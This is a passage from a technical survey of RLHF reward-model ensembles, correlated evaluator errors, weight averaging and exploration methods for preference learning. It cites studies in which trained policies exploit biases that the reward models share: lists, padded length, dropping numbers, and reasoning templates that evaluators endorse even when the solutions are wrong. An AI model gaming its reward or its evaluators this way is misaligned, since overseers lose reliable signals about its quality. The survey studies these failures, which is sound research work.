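To find shared errors, the researchers compared the outputs of trained policies with the preference data. They used the 770-million-parameter reward models and averaged the scores of ensemble members pretrained with different seeds.

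- On the assistant task, about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected responses alike. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the policy's responses were.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they had in common with the original post also doubled. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more.
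- Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers. A summary that asserts less has fewer chances to contradict its source.

Policies trained on individual ensemble members changed in the same ways. On the factuality task, changing the pretraining seed helped little more than changing the fine-tuning seed. The researchers suspect that all the reward models for this task rewarded the same simple strategy of writing less.

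Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to ensembles underestimating uncertainty far from the training data. Members tend to disagree about close calls that resemble the training data, but reinforcement learning can move the policy into a region where every member makes the same extrapolation error.

All the reward models in an ensemble can learn the same bias toward length. Suppose labelers compared summaries of 20 to 40 words and mildly preferred the longer ones because they left less out. Each of five reward models learns to add about 0.02 to the score for each extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across models. For a summary 50 words longer than usual, the models add 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their disagreement grows with distance from the data, but the shared error grows ten times as fast. Subtracting one standard deviation still leaves a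 bonus of 0.9 for padding.

### How pessimism can strengthen a shared formula

A response is penalized when the members' scores for it differ, so a format that every member overrates by the same amount gets no penalty. Suppose three answers to a prompt are equally good and equally likely under the reference model. All five members score a list 1.1 and a plain paragraph 1.0. They score an anecdote 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so its mean score is correct, but the standard deviation is 0.14. With β = 0.1, the optimal policies are as follows.

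| Reward | List | Paragraph | Anecdote | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| Mean | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.98 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 69% | 25% | 6% | 0.78 |

The penalty doesn't change the list's score, but the list's share still rises by 11 percentage points, because the anecdote loses most of its probability and the other two answers gain it in proportion to the probabilities they already had. Taking the minimum penalizes the anecdote even more and leaves it with less than 4%. Average gold reward would be the same in every row, because all three answers are equally good.

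Ensembling may also make separately trained policies more alike, even without a penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a policy becomes closely fitted to the reward model used to train it. Two developers with different single reward models might therefore get policies with different quirks. Averaging many members removes the individual errors that cause those differences but leaves the errors the members share, so two large ensembles trained the same way should produce nearly the same policy.

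Both effects are inferred from the formulas rather than measured. The rise in lists is the closest evidence, but that ensemble averaged its members' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues report the 50% figure for only three of the five policies trained on single members. If the other two reward models rewarded lists less, a pessimistic rule might have limited the increase somewhat.

### Errors across model families

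Ensemble members that differ only in their seeds are bound to have much in common. Research from 2025 and 2026 has also found large correlations between the errors of models from different companies, which might be expected to err more independently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some overlap is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But accurate models had more similar errors than weak ones, even after controlling for shared developers, so replacing an ensemble's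 members with better models may raise ρ.

Those models were answering questions, whereas Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models as judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

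k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which is 2.2 for the nine judges and can never exceed about 2.6, however many similar judges join. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, almost exactly the accuracy of its best member, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. A penalty for disagreement would have been zero for all 29 errors. The effective number of votes was also about 2 on a task closer to reward modeling, in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

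Smaller tests gave similar results. Afrin and Shihab had five judges select from 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Panels of all five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. Taking the minimum score or subtracting an uncertainty penalty did not beat the plain mean by more than chance could explain. But the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

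In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a policy on the combined judgments of several evaluator models. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but accuracy still fell late in training. The policy had learned to exploit an error that most of the evaluators shared, using reasoning templates that they endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

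### Scoring equally good answers

The reward model errors that matter most for diversity are those that give different scores to equally good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, and 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared the average ratings with the scores of six highly ranked reward models. The scores tracked human ratings less well among responses of similar quality and among responses that annotators disagreed about. The researchers argue that reward models give different scores to answers people like equally, and that training therefore overvalues one of them.

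The drop in correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because correlation also falls when responses vary less in quality. If true quality and a reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the model's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. Among responses whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.29, although the reward model is no less accurate. When annotators disagree, their average rating is also noisier, which lowers the correlation further. But errors of the usual size are enough to cause harm here, because any difference between the scores of equally good answers is an error.

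It also matters whether the six reward models score the same answers highest. Averaging brings the answers' scores closer together if each model scores a different answer highest, but not if they all score the same one highest. The correlations with human ratings don't show which is the case. A direct test would be to compare the six models' scores with one another on answers that people rated equally.

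Jiang and colleagues also found that different language models write similar answers, and they warn that ensembles of models may therefore lack real diversity. In their data, the average similarity between two models' responses to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better baseline. Among pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20 to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. The responses Jiang and colleagues studied passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

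Even the critics found strong convergence when they asked 15 recent models from three companies for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared it to a river, though time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The critics did not re-examine the reward model scores. If preference datasets consist mostly of such common responses, they may lack the same unusual answers even when they are built from different companies' models, and reward models trained on them could share those gaps.

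### Different base models and different data

Remedies work by reducing the share of the error that members have in common. Suppose each member's error has variance 1, of which 0.3 comes from the base model's pretraining, 0.4 from the preference data and 0.3 from the fine-tuning seed. If five members use the same base model and data, the error of their mean has variance 0.76. Giving each member its own base model lowers this to 0.52, and giving each its own data as well lowers it to 0.20, provided the errors are then fully independent.

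Base models also contribute errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models, favor different values. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models tend to rank their own base model's responses higher than other reward models do, though the effect is small and separate from that of training data. Members of an ensemble built entirely on the policy's base model may therefore share a preference for the way the policy already writes. Mixing base models would turn part of that preference into disagreement, which a penalty can act on.

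Using different base models cannot correct a bias in the labels. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note that labelers often rely on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. A second dataset helps only if its labelers use different shortcuts. More varied ensemble members can also reduce the diversity of outputs, since they may disagree more about unusual good responses as well as overrated formulaic ones, and a pessimistic rule penalizes both.

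### Averaging weights instead of scores

WARM, introduced by Ramé and colleagues, fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model, using different settings and data orders, then averages their weights into a single model. This works because the shared pretraining usually keeps their weights close enough for the average to perform well. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than one reward model.

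In a simplified model by Ramé and colleagues, if a fraction p of training runs learn a feature of the text, averaging the reward models' scores gives that feature influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights gives it influence proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn has 4.5 times the influence of one that 20% learn under score averaging, and about 20 times under weight averaging. Weight averaging therefore suppresses quirks that few runs share, such as memorized labeling mistakes, but a bias that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full influence. The researchers acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on length, WARM, their weight-averaging method, probably will too. By the same arithmetic, WARM would probably also discount an ability that only a few runs acquire, such as recognizing a good joke in dialect.

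On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with WARM on six reward models beat a policy trained with the best single one in 79.4% of comparisons. But the same large model had labeled the training data and judged the comparisons, so matching its biases counted as quality. Later results have been mixed. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that WARM reduced over-optimization in a 2-billion-parameter model, though less than the paper's own method did. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), WARM did not stop training from amplifying a bias that the reward models shared.

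WARM also works poorly with the other remedies. It requires shared pretraining, so it cannot combine different base models, and it produces a single score, so a pessimistic rule has no disagreement to use.

### Checking against outside evidence

Finding a shared error requires a measure of quality other than the members' scores. A single held-out judge is not enough, even if its errors are independent of the members', because those errors make every member look wrong by the same amount on the same response, just as a shared error would. Afrin and Shihab show that two judges solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the members'. One measures each member's error against both judges and computes the covariance between the two sets of measurements, so that the judges' own errors cancel on average.

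Such judges are hard to find for open-ended writing. In the same paper, the scores of two held-out judges from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where at least one of them must have been a poor guide. Even on mathematics, where exact answers were available, 80 pairs of responses were far too few to bound the error usefully. Afrin and Shihab estimate that about 100,000 would be needed.

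The method Eisenstein and colleagues used, counting lists, words and copied passages during training, takes less work because it requires no judge, and a rise from 8% to 50% is hard to miss. But it catches only the formulas that someone thinks to count. New human labels on the policy's own responses could catch others, provided the labelers do not share the bias. Choosing those responses by ensemble disagreement would tend to miss shared errors, because the members agree when they make the same mistake.

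## Seeking uncertain responses while collecting preference labels

Pessimism suits a developer who has finished collecting preference labels and must decide how far to trust the scores. A developer who can still collect labels can show an uncertain response to a rater and find out how good it is, which is the main argument for optimism. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, point out that acting on an optimistic estimate either finds a good response or produces a label that helps correct the estimate. Correcting an overrated response at this stage takes only a few labels, whereas the same response would do lasting harm in a finished model.

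In online preference learning, the developer collects labels during training. In each round, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a rater compares two of them. The developer then refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and updates the policy for the next round. Online DPO runs the same loop without a separate reward model. Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training.

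### What the current policy rarely writes

The simplest version of the loop samples both responses from the current policy, and researchers call this passive exploration. A response can win a comparison only if the policy generates it. If the policy generates a certain good response with probability 0.1%, a pair of samples includes it about 0.2% of the time, and about 500 pairs for that prompt would give a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Few training runs repeat a prompt that often, so the policy would have to learn the response's value from similar responses to other prompts. Each update also raises the probability of responses that won, which can lower the probability of those that never appeared.

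A weak KL penalty makes the problem worse, because the best policy may then depend on responses that the reference model almost never produces. Suppose the reference model produces the better of two responses one time in a million, and that response's true reward is 0.2 higher. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy produces it about 485 times as often as the other, but passive sampling would need about a million samples to find it.

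Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this for online DPO with two possible responses and β below about 0.087. For some reference models, there is a fixed chance that every policy in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best achievable objective by at least 1/8. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01, and 36 billion at β = 0.005. The proof uses a worst-case reference model that rarely gives the better response, but good responses that are unusual are also rare under the reference model.

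### Choosing which pair to label

A developer can improve the odds of finding a rare response by sampling many candidates and sending only two to the rater. With 100 candidates, a response with a probability of 0.1% appears at least once 9.5% of the time. The developer then needs a rule for choosing the pair, and most rules estimate uncertainty with an ensemble or another method.

The upper confidence bound rule shows the response with the highest r + c·u, the optimistic end of the reward interval. Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward model at random, for example one ensemble member, and shows the response it scores highest. Double Thompson sampling repeats the draw to get a second response, redrawing if both models score the same response highest. Infomax picks the pair of responses for which the ensemble members' predicted preferences vary the most.

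The table shows how four ensemble members might score three candidates.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Mean | Mean plus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer in verse | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.24 |
| Answer as dialogue | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.17 |

The mean always ranks the plain answer first, although two of the four members score another response higher. The upper confidence bound picks the verse every time until new labels change the scores. Thompson sampling shows the plain answer half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so each member's highest-scoring response is sometimes shown. With double Thompson sampling, the verse appears in 58% of the pairs. Infomax compares the verse with the dialogue, because the members disagree most about that pair.

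Drawing one ensemble member at a time reveals that the members rate different responses highest, which averaging their scores hides. But Thompson sampling will not show a response that every member underrates, because no member rates it highest. Infomax can also miss that response if the members all underrate it by the same amount. Exploration that relies on disagreement can therefore miss responses that all members underrate, just as an ensemble penalty can miss responses that they all overrate.

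### How many labels exploration saves

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) gave the first strong evidence that these rules reduce the number of labels needed to tune language models. They used an epistemic neural network, a reward model that takes an index z as an extra input. Each value of z selects one plausible reward function, so sampling z at random draws a plausible reward function. Their version was an ensemble of ten small heads on a frozen backbone, Google's Gemini Nano.

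For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 candidates, and one of the exploration rules selected two. A larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro, simulated the rater. The researchers then measured how often the best of 100 responses, as scored by the learned reward model, beat an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing only about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000.

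Infomax did well early but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses labels on any uncertain response, even those that earlier labels have shown to be poor. The best rule without uncertainty estimates, Boltzmann exploration, favors responses with high predicted reward. On one prompt, the simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 comparisons, the model trained with Boltzmann exploration still favored the less preferred response. The model trained with double Thompson sampling was also wrong at times, but its confidence interval continued to include the right answer, and its prediction eventually became correct.

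Gemini Nano stayed fixed in these experiments, so the candidates could not improve. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed this limit in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* with SEA, a method that updates the policy and the ensemble together. They found that a version with a fixed policy stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

A policy that learns only from the raters' labels moves toward responses that look good on average, and may stop generating the ones that individual ensemble members score highest. Liu and colleagues warn that this can "average out" the epistemic uncertainty that exploration depends on. SEA therefore also trains the policy on comparisons labeled by randomly chosen ensemble members, so that it keeps generating responses that individual members score highly. This improved results in their tests with a 1-billion-parameter policy.

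SEA draws one ensemble member and shows the response it scores highest. The choice of the second response depends on who gives the labels. Users of a live product should see two good responses, so SEA draws another member and shows the response that member scores highest. Paid annotators can tolerate a bad response, so SEA picks the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. In experiments on Reddit summaries, the rule for live users gave the best responses during training, while the rule for annotators gave the best final policy for a given number of labels. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone gave the worst responses during training.

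SEA reached the same win rates as passive exploration with between a fifth and a half as many labels. Liu and colleagues also tested active preference learning (APL), an earlier method that chooses pairs by the gap between the rewards the policy implies. APL saved many labels with a 1-billion-parameter policy but almost none with a 6.9-billion-parameter one, so results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

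Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report much larger savings. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with an ensemble of 100 small networks, updating the model and the ensemble after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the model generated 16 responses, and the infomax rule chose two. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline training on 200,000. They extrapolated the often-quoted 1,000-fold saving at a million labels from a curve fitted to their results.

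Exploration accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, since online training without uncertainty estimates also did much better than offline training. Infomax worked well here, although it did worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. This may be because the policy now improved during training, so fewer of the 16 candidates were poor responses that wasted labels.

In one of their examples, the task was to classify a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." In another example, a reading question, both responses in the most informative pair gave the same answer, but one supported it by explaining the history and the other by quoting the article. Infomax therefore collects comparisons between responses that differ in meaning or reasoning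 as well as wording.

All three groups measured win rates, mostly using a single reward model as the simulated rater. Such a rater has one true score for each response, and each prompt usually has one best response. These experiments can show how quickly a method finds that response, but not whether the final policy keeps several equally good ones.

### Adding optimism to the loss

The second family of methods avoids estimating uncertainty. It changes the training loss so that the policy itself moves toward less familiar responses, which then appear in the comparisons. In XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, each round pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. The new policy then minimizes

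α Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log sigmoid(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, where y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l the one that lost. The first sum, over responses ỹ from the reference model, is the exploration bonus. Minimizing it makes those responses less likely. The weight α sets the bonus's strength, and setting it to zero gives almost exactly online DPO.

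SELM reaches nearly the same loss from a different starting point. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, begin with a reward model that must fit the labels and also give a high reward to the best response it can find. Where the labels leave the reward open, this second requirement raises it. They then rewrite the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, and minimize

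L_DPO + αβ · E_ref[log π(y)],

where L_DPO is the DPO loss and E_ref is the average over responses from the reference model.

Both bonuses assume that responses the reference model often writes are the familiar ones, rather than measuring uncertainty directly. Xie and colleagues describe their term as encouraging diverse responses, but it rewards distance from the reference model, which can reduce diversity. Suppose the reference model splits its output evenly between two good answers. The bonus favors a policy that gives one answer 98% of the time over a policy that keeps the even split, because the average of −log π over the reference model's responses is 1.97 for the first policy and 0.69 for the second.

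The gradient also shows that the bonus amplifies whatever changes training has already made. If each response has its own adjustable score, a small step on the bonus changes that score in proportion to π(y) − π_ref(y), so scores rise for responses the policy already writes more often than the reference model does and fall for those it writes less often. That helps if the policy has started to favor a good unusual response, but it could also speed up a collapse into formulaic responses. The DPO loss limits both effects, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to outweigh the bonus as labels accumulate.

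SELM's tests used three rounds of training, with a small reward model in place of human raters. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose by 16.24 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and 11.75 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Those gains are relative to the models before preference training, so much of the improvement may come from DPO itself. SELM also beat repeated rounds of ordinary DPO in direct comparisons. XPO matched other versions of DPO with much less preference data in its preliminary test. However, the SEA experiments found only a small gain over passive exploration at 1 billion parameters, and it did not hold for larger policies.

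### A bonus that cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind such bonuses. In its simplest form, the theory gives the reward model a bonus equal to the best value any policy could reach under it:

max over π of { E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) } = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)].

Substituting DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), for r gives

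β log E_ref[π/π_ref] = β log Σ π(y) = β log 1 = 0.

The bonus is zero for every policy, so training with it leads to the same policies as training without it. This happens because Bradley-Terry rewards are defined only up to a constant for each prompt. Raising every reward for a prompt by 1 raises the bonus by 1 but does not encourage the policy to produce new responses.

The losses that developers use in practice avoid this problem. SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference model's responses, so adding a constant to every reward no longer raises the bonus. This leaves −β · E_ref[log(π/π_ref)], which differs from SELM's term only by a constant that does not depend on the policy. XPO uses a similar term, derived by a different argument. VPO, a related method, avoids the problem by using rejected responses to approximate the idealized distribution in its theory. The proof therefore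 undermines one justification for these methods but does not show that they fail to explore.

The flaw is more serious when the developer replaces the usual KL penalty with a related measure of distance. Forward KL, for example, averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses. The theoretical bonus then becomes E_ref[log(π/π_ref)], which is highest when the policy equals the reference model. This is SELM's term with the sign reversed. It pushes a response's probability up with strength π_ref/π. If the policy gives two responses 10% each, and the reference model gives them 50% and 5%, the pushes are 5 and 0.5, so the bonus favors the response that is more common under the reference model.

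The correction, called the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), requires the bonus to favor a response less the more often past policies have sampled it. That history can't be computed exactly, so Li and colleagues use the reference model's probability instead. Under the usual KL penalty, the simplest version adds a bonus of −E_ref[π(y)]. This pushes down a response with a reference probability of 50% ten times as hard as one with 5%, which leaves more probability for rare responses. In the example with an evenly split reference model, this bonus is neutral, because a policy that gives one answer 98% of the time gets the same bonus as one that keeps the even split. The terms in XPO and SELM also meet GEB's requirement.

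Li and colleagues trained two models for three rounds, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model to choose the preferred responses. The table shows how often the policies trained with the usual KL penalty beat the original models on held-out prompts.

| Training | Mistral-Instruct | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| Uncorrected bonus | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
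| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.71–81.00% | 74.34–74.98% |

The uncorrected bonus made no difference, as the proof implies. GEB's gains are real but small. Over five runs with Mistral, the best version raised the average from 77.49% to 80.60%. With Llama, the three versions gained 1.0 to 1.7 points, and one of those gains was not statistically significant. The researchers also chose the best-performing bonus weight from several values, whereas DPO without a bonus has no such weight to tune.

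Some of the gain may not come from exploration. In practice, Li and colleagues applied the bonus only to rejected responses, which raised the best Mistral result from 79.78% to 81.00%. The bonus and DPO both lower the probability of rejected responses, so the bonus may partly act like a stronger DPO update.

### Theory since 2025

Under the earlier guarantees for online preference learning, including XPO's, the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this growth to comparisons with low-reward responses. Suppose two responses have rewards of 5 and 6, and the reference model's response has a reward of 0. The first beats the reference response 99.3% of the time and the second 99.8%, so telling them apart this way takes a great many labels. In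 a direct comparison, the better one wins 73% of the time.

The SE-POPO method makes two changes. It bases the bonus on the predicted probability of beating an opponent instead of on the reward, and the opponent is a recent policy that the developer replaces from time to time. The number of labels SE-POPO needs grows only polynomially with the reward range. The choice of opponent should also affect diversity. Two excellent stories in different styles may both beat the reference model's story almost every time, and a reward model trained only on those comparisons has little basis for scoring the two stories equally.

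*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a broad family of penalties that includes KL. Its first algorithm adds an explicit uncertainty bonus, which is large for a pair of responses if two reward functions could agree closely on all earlier comparisons and still disagree about this pair. The algorithm's total shortfall from the optimal policy over T rounds grows in proportion to log T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only about doubles it.

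Computing that bonus requires solving a hard optimization problem in every round, so Wu and colleagues propose a second algorithm that avoids this problem. It chooses responses according to how sensitive the optimal policy is to small changes in the reward, and the final policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that many existing bonuses depend on averages over the current policy's responses, which are hard to estimate from past data with limited coverage. Its own bonus depends on the data collected so far.

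These guarantees concern how quickly a policy approaches the best objective value. A policy can meet them without giving varied answers, unless the KL penalty makes the optimal policy varied.

### Varied data and a varied policy

Exploration can make the collected responses more varied without doing the same for the final policy. In the GEB experiments, even the collected responses were at most slightly more varied than with DPO. In the last round of sampling, the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.2700 with DPO and between 0.2694 and 0.2738 with the three versions of GEB, an increase of at most 1.4%. GEB's samples did include more responses that were unlikely under the reference model. These distinct-n scores are computed over the whole set of samples, so they do not show how much the answers to any one prompt differed.

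A test on mathematics gave a larger effect. Li and colleagues removed the training problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could solve within two attempts, leaving 12,000 that it was less likely to answer correctly. After training on these, the model's average pass@16 on three test sets was 56.94% with DPO and 62.75% with the best version of GEB. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, pass@16 was 23.23% with DPO and 29.48% with GEB. Exploration evidently helped the model solve more problems, but a higher pass@16 could reflect more varied answers, greater skill, or both.

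A small simulation in the same paper gives the clearest example of varied exploration ending in a single answer. A policy chose among 1,000 options, and the best one had a low starting probability. With DPO, the policy never found the best option and settled on a worse one. With GEB, it found the best option and put its probability on that one instead. Asghari and colleagues' evaluation also allowed only one answer per prompt, because the policy always chose its most probable next token. During label collection, the policy had sampled from the five most probable tokens to get varied responses.

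Better data can still protect variety in the final policy by correcting false differences in reward. In the earlier example with β = 0.05, a reward error of 0.2 gave one of two equally good answers 98% of the output. If new labels reduce the error to 0.02, the split becomes 60–40. But when two answers are nearly equal, n direct comparisons measure the gap between their rewards with a standard error of about 2/√n, so reducing the error to 0.02 takes about 10,000 comparisons. A reward model can reduce this number by generalizing across similar responses, but exploration rules designed to find the best response give little priority to measuring such small gaps.

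A developer who wants the final policy to stay varied can include uncertainty about the reward in the training objective, as GX-Chen and colleagues do in ROSA, a method that scores sets of responses. Suppose there are m equally plausible reward functions, and each rewards a different single response. All m responses then have the same average reward, so a policy trained on that average can do as well by always giving one of them as by mixing them. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when ROSA scores sets of two or more responses, its only optimal policy gives each of the m responses with probability 1/m.

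Thompson sampling would show the responses to a rater with these same probabilities, but its variety fades as labels rule out reward functions. ROSA's variety would also fade if the developer kept updating the reward functions and they differed only for lack of data. If the reward functions represent raters with different tastes, the policy would keep giving each group's favorite no matter how many labels the developer collected.

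## Paying the model for novelty during reinforcement learning

The exploration rules for collecting labels favor responses whose reward is uncertain, and they help when a rater resolves that uncertainty. A novelty bonus instead rewards text that the policy rarely writes or that puts the model in an unfamiliar internal state. Suppose raters have scored thousands of limericks about tax law, but the policy almost never writes one. The models in a reward ensemble would give a new one similar scores, so an uncertainty bonus would be close to zero, while a novelty bonus would be large. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so the reward is known exactly, but a novelty bonus can still favor an unusual solution.

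Novelty bonuses need no new labels, but this also means that no rater corrects the policy when an unusual response is bad. The General Exploratory Bonus is a partial exception, because it uses how rare responses are under the reference model to decide which ones raters should see.

### Curiosity-driven RLHF

The method that Sun and colleagues tested on Reddit summaries in 2025 adapts an older reinforcement learning technique that gave agents extra reward for reaching states they could not predict. In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, so each new token leads to a new state.

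A small network trains alongside the policy. It predicts the reference model's encoded hidden state after each new token, using the encoded hidden state before the token and the policy's embedding of the token. The prediction error is the bonus, so tokens that lead to unfamiliar hidden states get a larger bonus. A token gets no bonus if it was the policy's most probable choice at that point, which leaves about 20% of tokens eligible.

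The network keeps learning, so its error falls for states that the policy visits often, and the bonus for those states falls relative to the bonus for unfamiliar ones. Sun and colleagues standardize the bonuses before adding them to the reward with a weight of 0.04 to 0.08. Because of this standardization, an equal fall in error everywhere would not shrink the bonuses.

The table shows distinct n-gram scores for ten summaries of each post. The last two columns show what share of the diversity lost in RLHF the bonus recovered, measured first by distinct n-grams and then by embedding similarity.

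| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with curiosity | Recovered, wording | Recovered, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.4041 | 0.2132 | 0.2839 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3575 | 0.1180 | 0.1360 | 8% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3672 | 0.1724 | 0.2418 | 36% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3539 | 0.2281 | 0.2920 | 51% | 11% |

The bonus recovered more variety in wording than in meaning for every model. On general instructions, for example, Gemma-2B with the curiosity bonus had a slightly higher distinct n-gram score than after supervised fine-tuning (0.190 against 0.186), but its responses were more alike in meaning. Gemma-7B was the only model that Sun and colleagues trained with LoRA, so its weak result may not be due to its size.

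Reward scores on the summaries rose from 0.90 to 0.95 for Gemma-2B and stayed at 2.02 for Gemma-7B. These scores come from the same reward model used to train the policy, so they cannot reveal over-optimization.

The human and GPT-4 comparisons mostly measured diversity too. GPT-4 saw two sets of ten responses to each of 50 prompts and picked the more varied set or called a tie. On summaries, it picked the curiosity model's set 58% of the time for Gemma-2B, 46% for Gemma-7B, 58% for Llama-3.2-1B and 56% for Llama-3.2-3B. Human annotators compared variety of structure and phrasing on 25 prompts per dataset and preferred the curiosity model's sets for all four models.

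GPT-4 judged the quality of summaries from two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, one trained with curiosity and one with ordinary RLHF. It preferred the curiosity model's summary 27 times and the ordinary model's 23 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each summary was the one the reward model scored highest out of ten, so the comparison is weak evidence about typical samples. MT-Bench, a set of general questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10, provides better evidence. All four models scored higher on it with curiosity, by 0.10 to 0.47 points.

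Sun and colleagues also found that raising the KL weight β from 0.05 to 0.075 made Gemma-2B's outputs more varied, with or without the bonus, but lowered the reward score. The optimal-policy formula predicts this increase in variety, but Kirk and colleagues found the opposite in 2023.

### Counting final answers

On mathematics problems, novelty can be measured by counting the number of times, N, that the policy has given each final answer to a question. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports that models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over many samples. The bonus for an answer is proportional to 1/√N, so it falls to half its initial size on the answer's fourth appearance and to a tenth on the hundredth.

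One reason to add such a bonus is that losing variety on some questions also reduces it on others. As the policy concentrated on correct answers to questions it had solved, its answers to unsolved questions also became less varied, even though the unsolved questions provided no training signal.

The plain count bonus helped the policy solve more training questions but did not reliably improve results on new ones. The researchers suspect that it sent the policy back to wrong answers too often. The checker makes no errors, so one visit is enough to rule out a wrong answer. They therefore tried subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus on its first three appearances and a negative one after its fourth. They also tried a penalty that depends only on how many other samples in the current batch give the same answer.

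The table shows results at the end of training on a set of medium-difficulty problems, averaged over four mathematics test sets and three runs.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, pass@1 | Llama-3.1-8B, pass@32 | Qwen-2.5-7B, pass@1 | Qwen-2.5-7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
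| Penalty for repeats in the batch | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

For Llama, the higher pass@32 came from a smaller decline late in training. At its best checkpoint, the model without a bonus had reached 47.4%, about the same as the 46.9% with the penalty for repeats.

The extra variety also came mostly from questions the policy could not yet answer. In batches of eight samples, the penalty raised the number of different answers from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions but left it at 2.3 on solved ones. Counting final answers cannot reward a second sound method, because an algebraic solution and a geometric one that reach the same number count as the same answer.

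### Novelty inside the model

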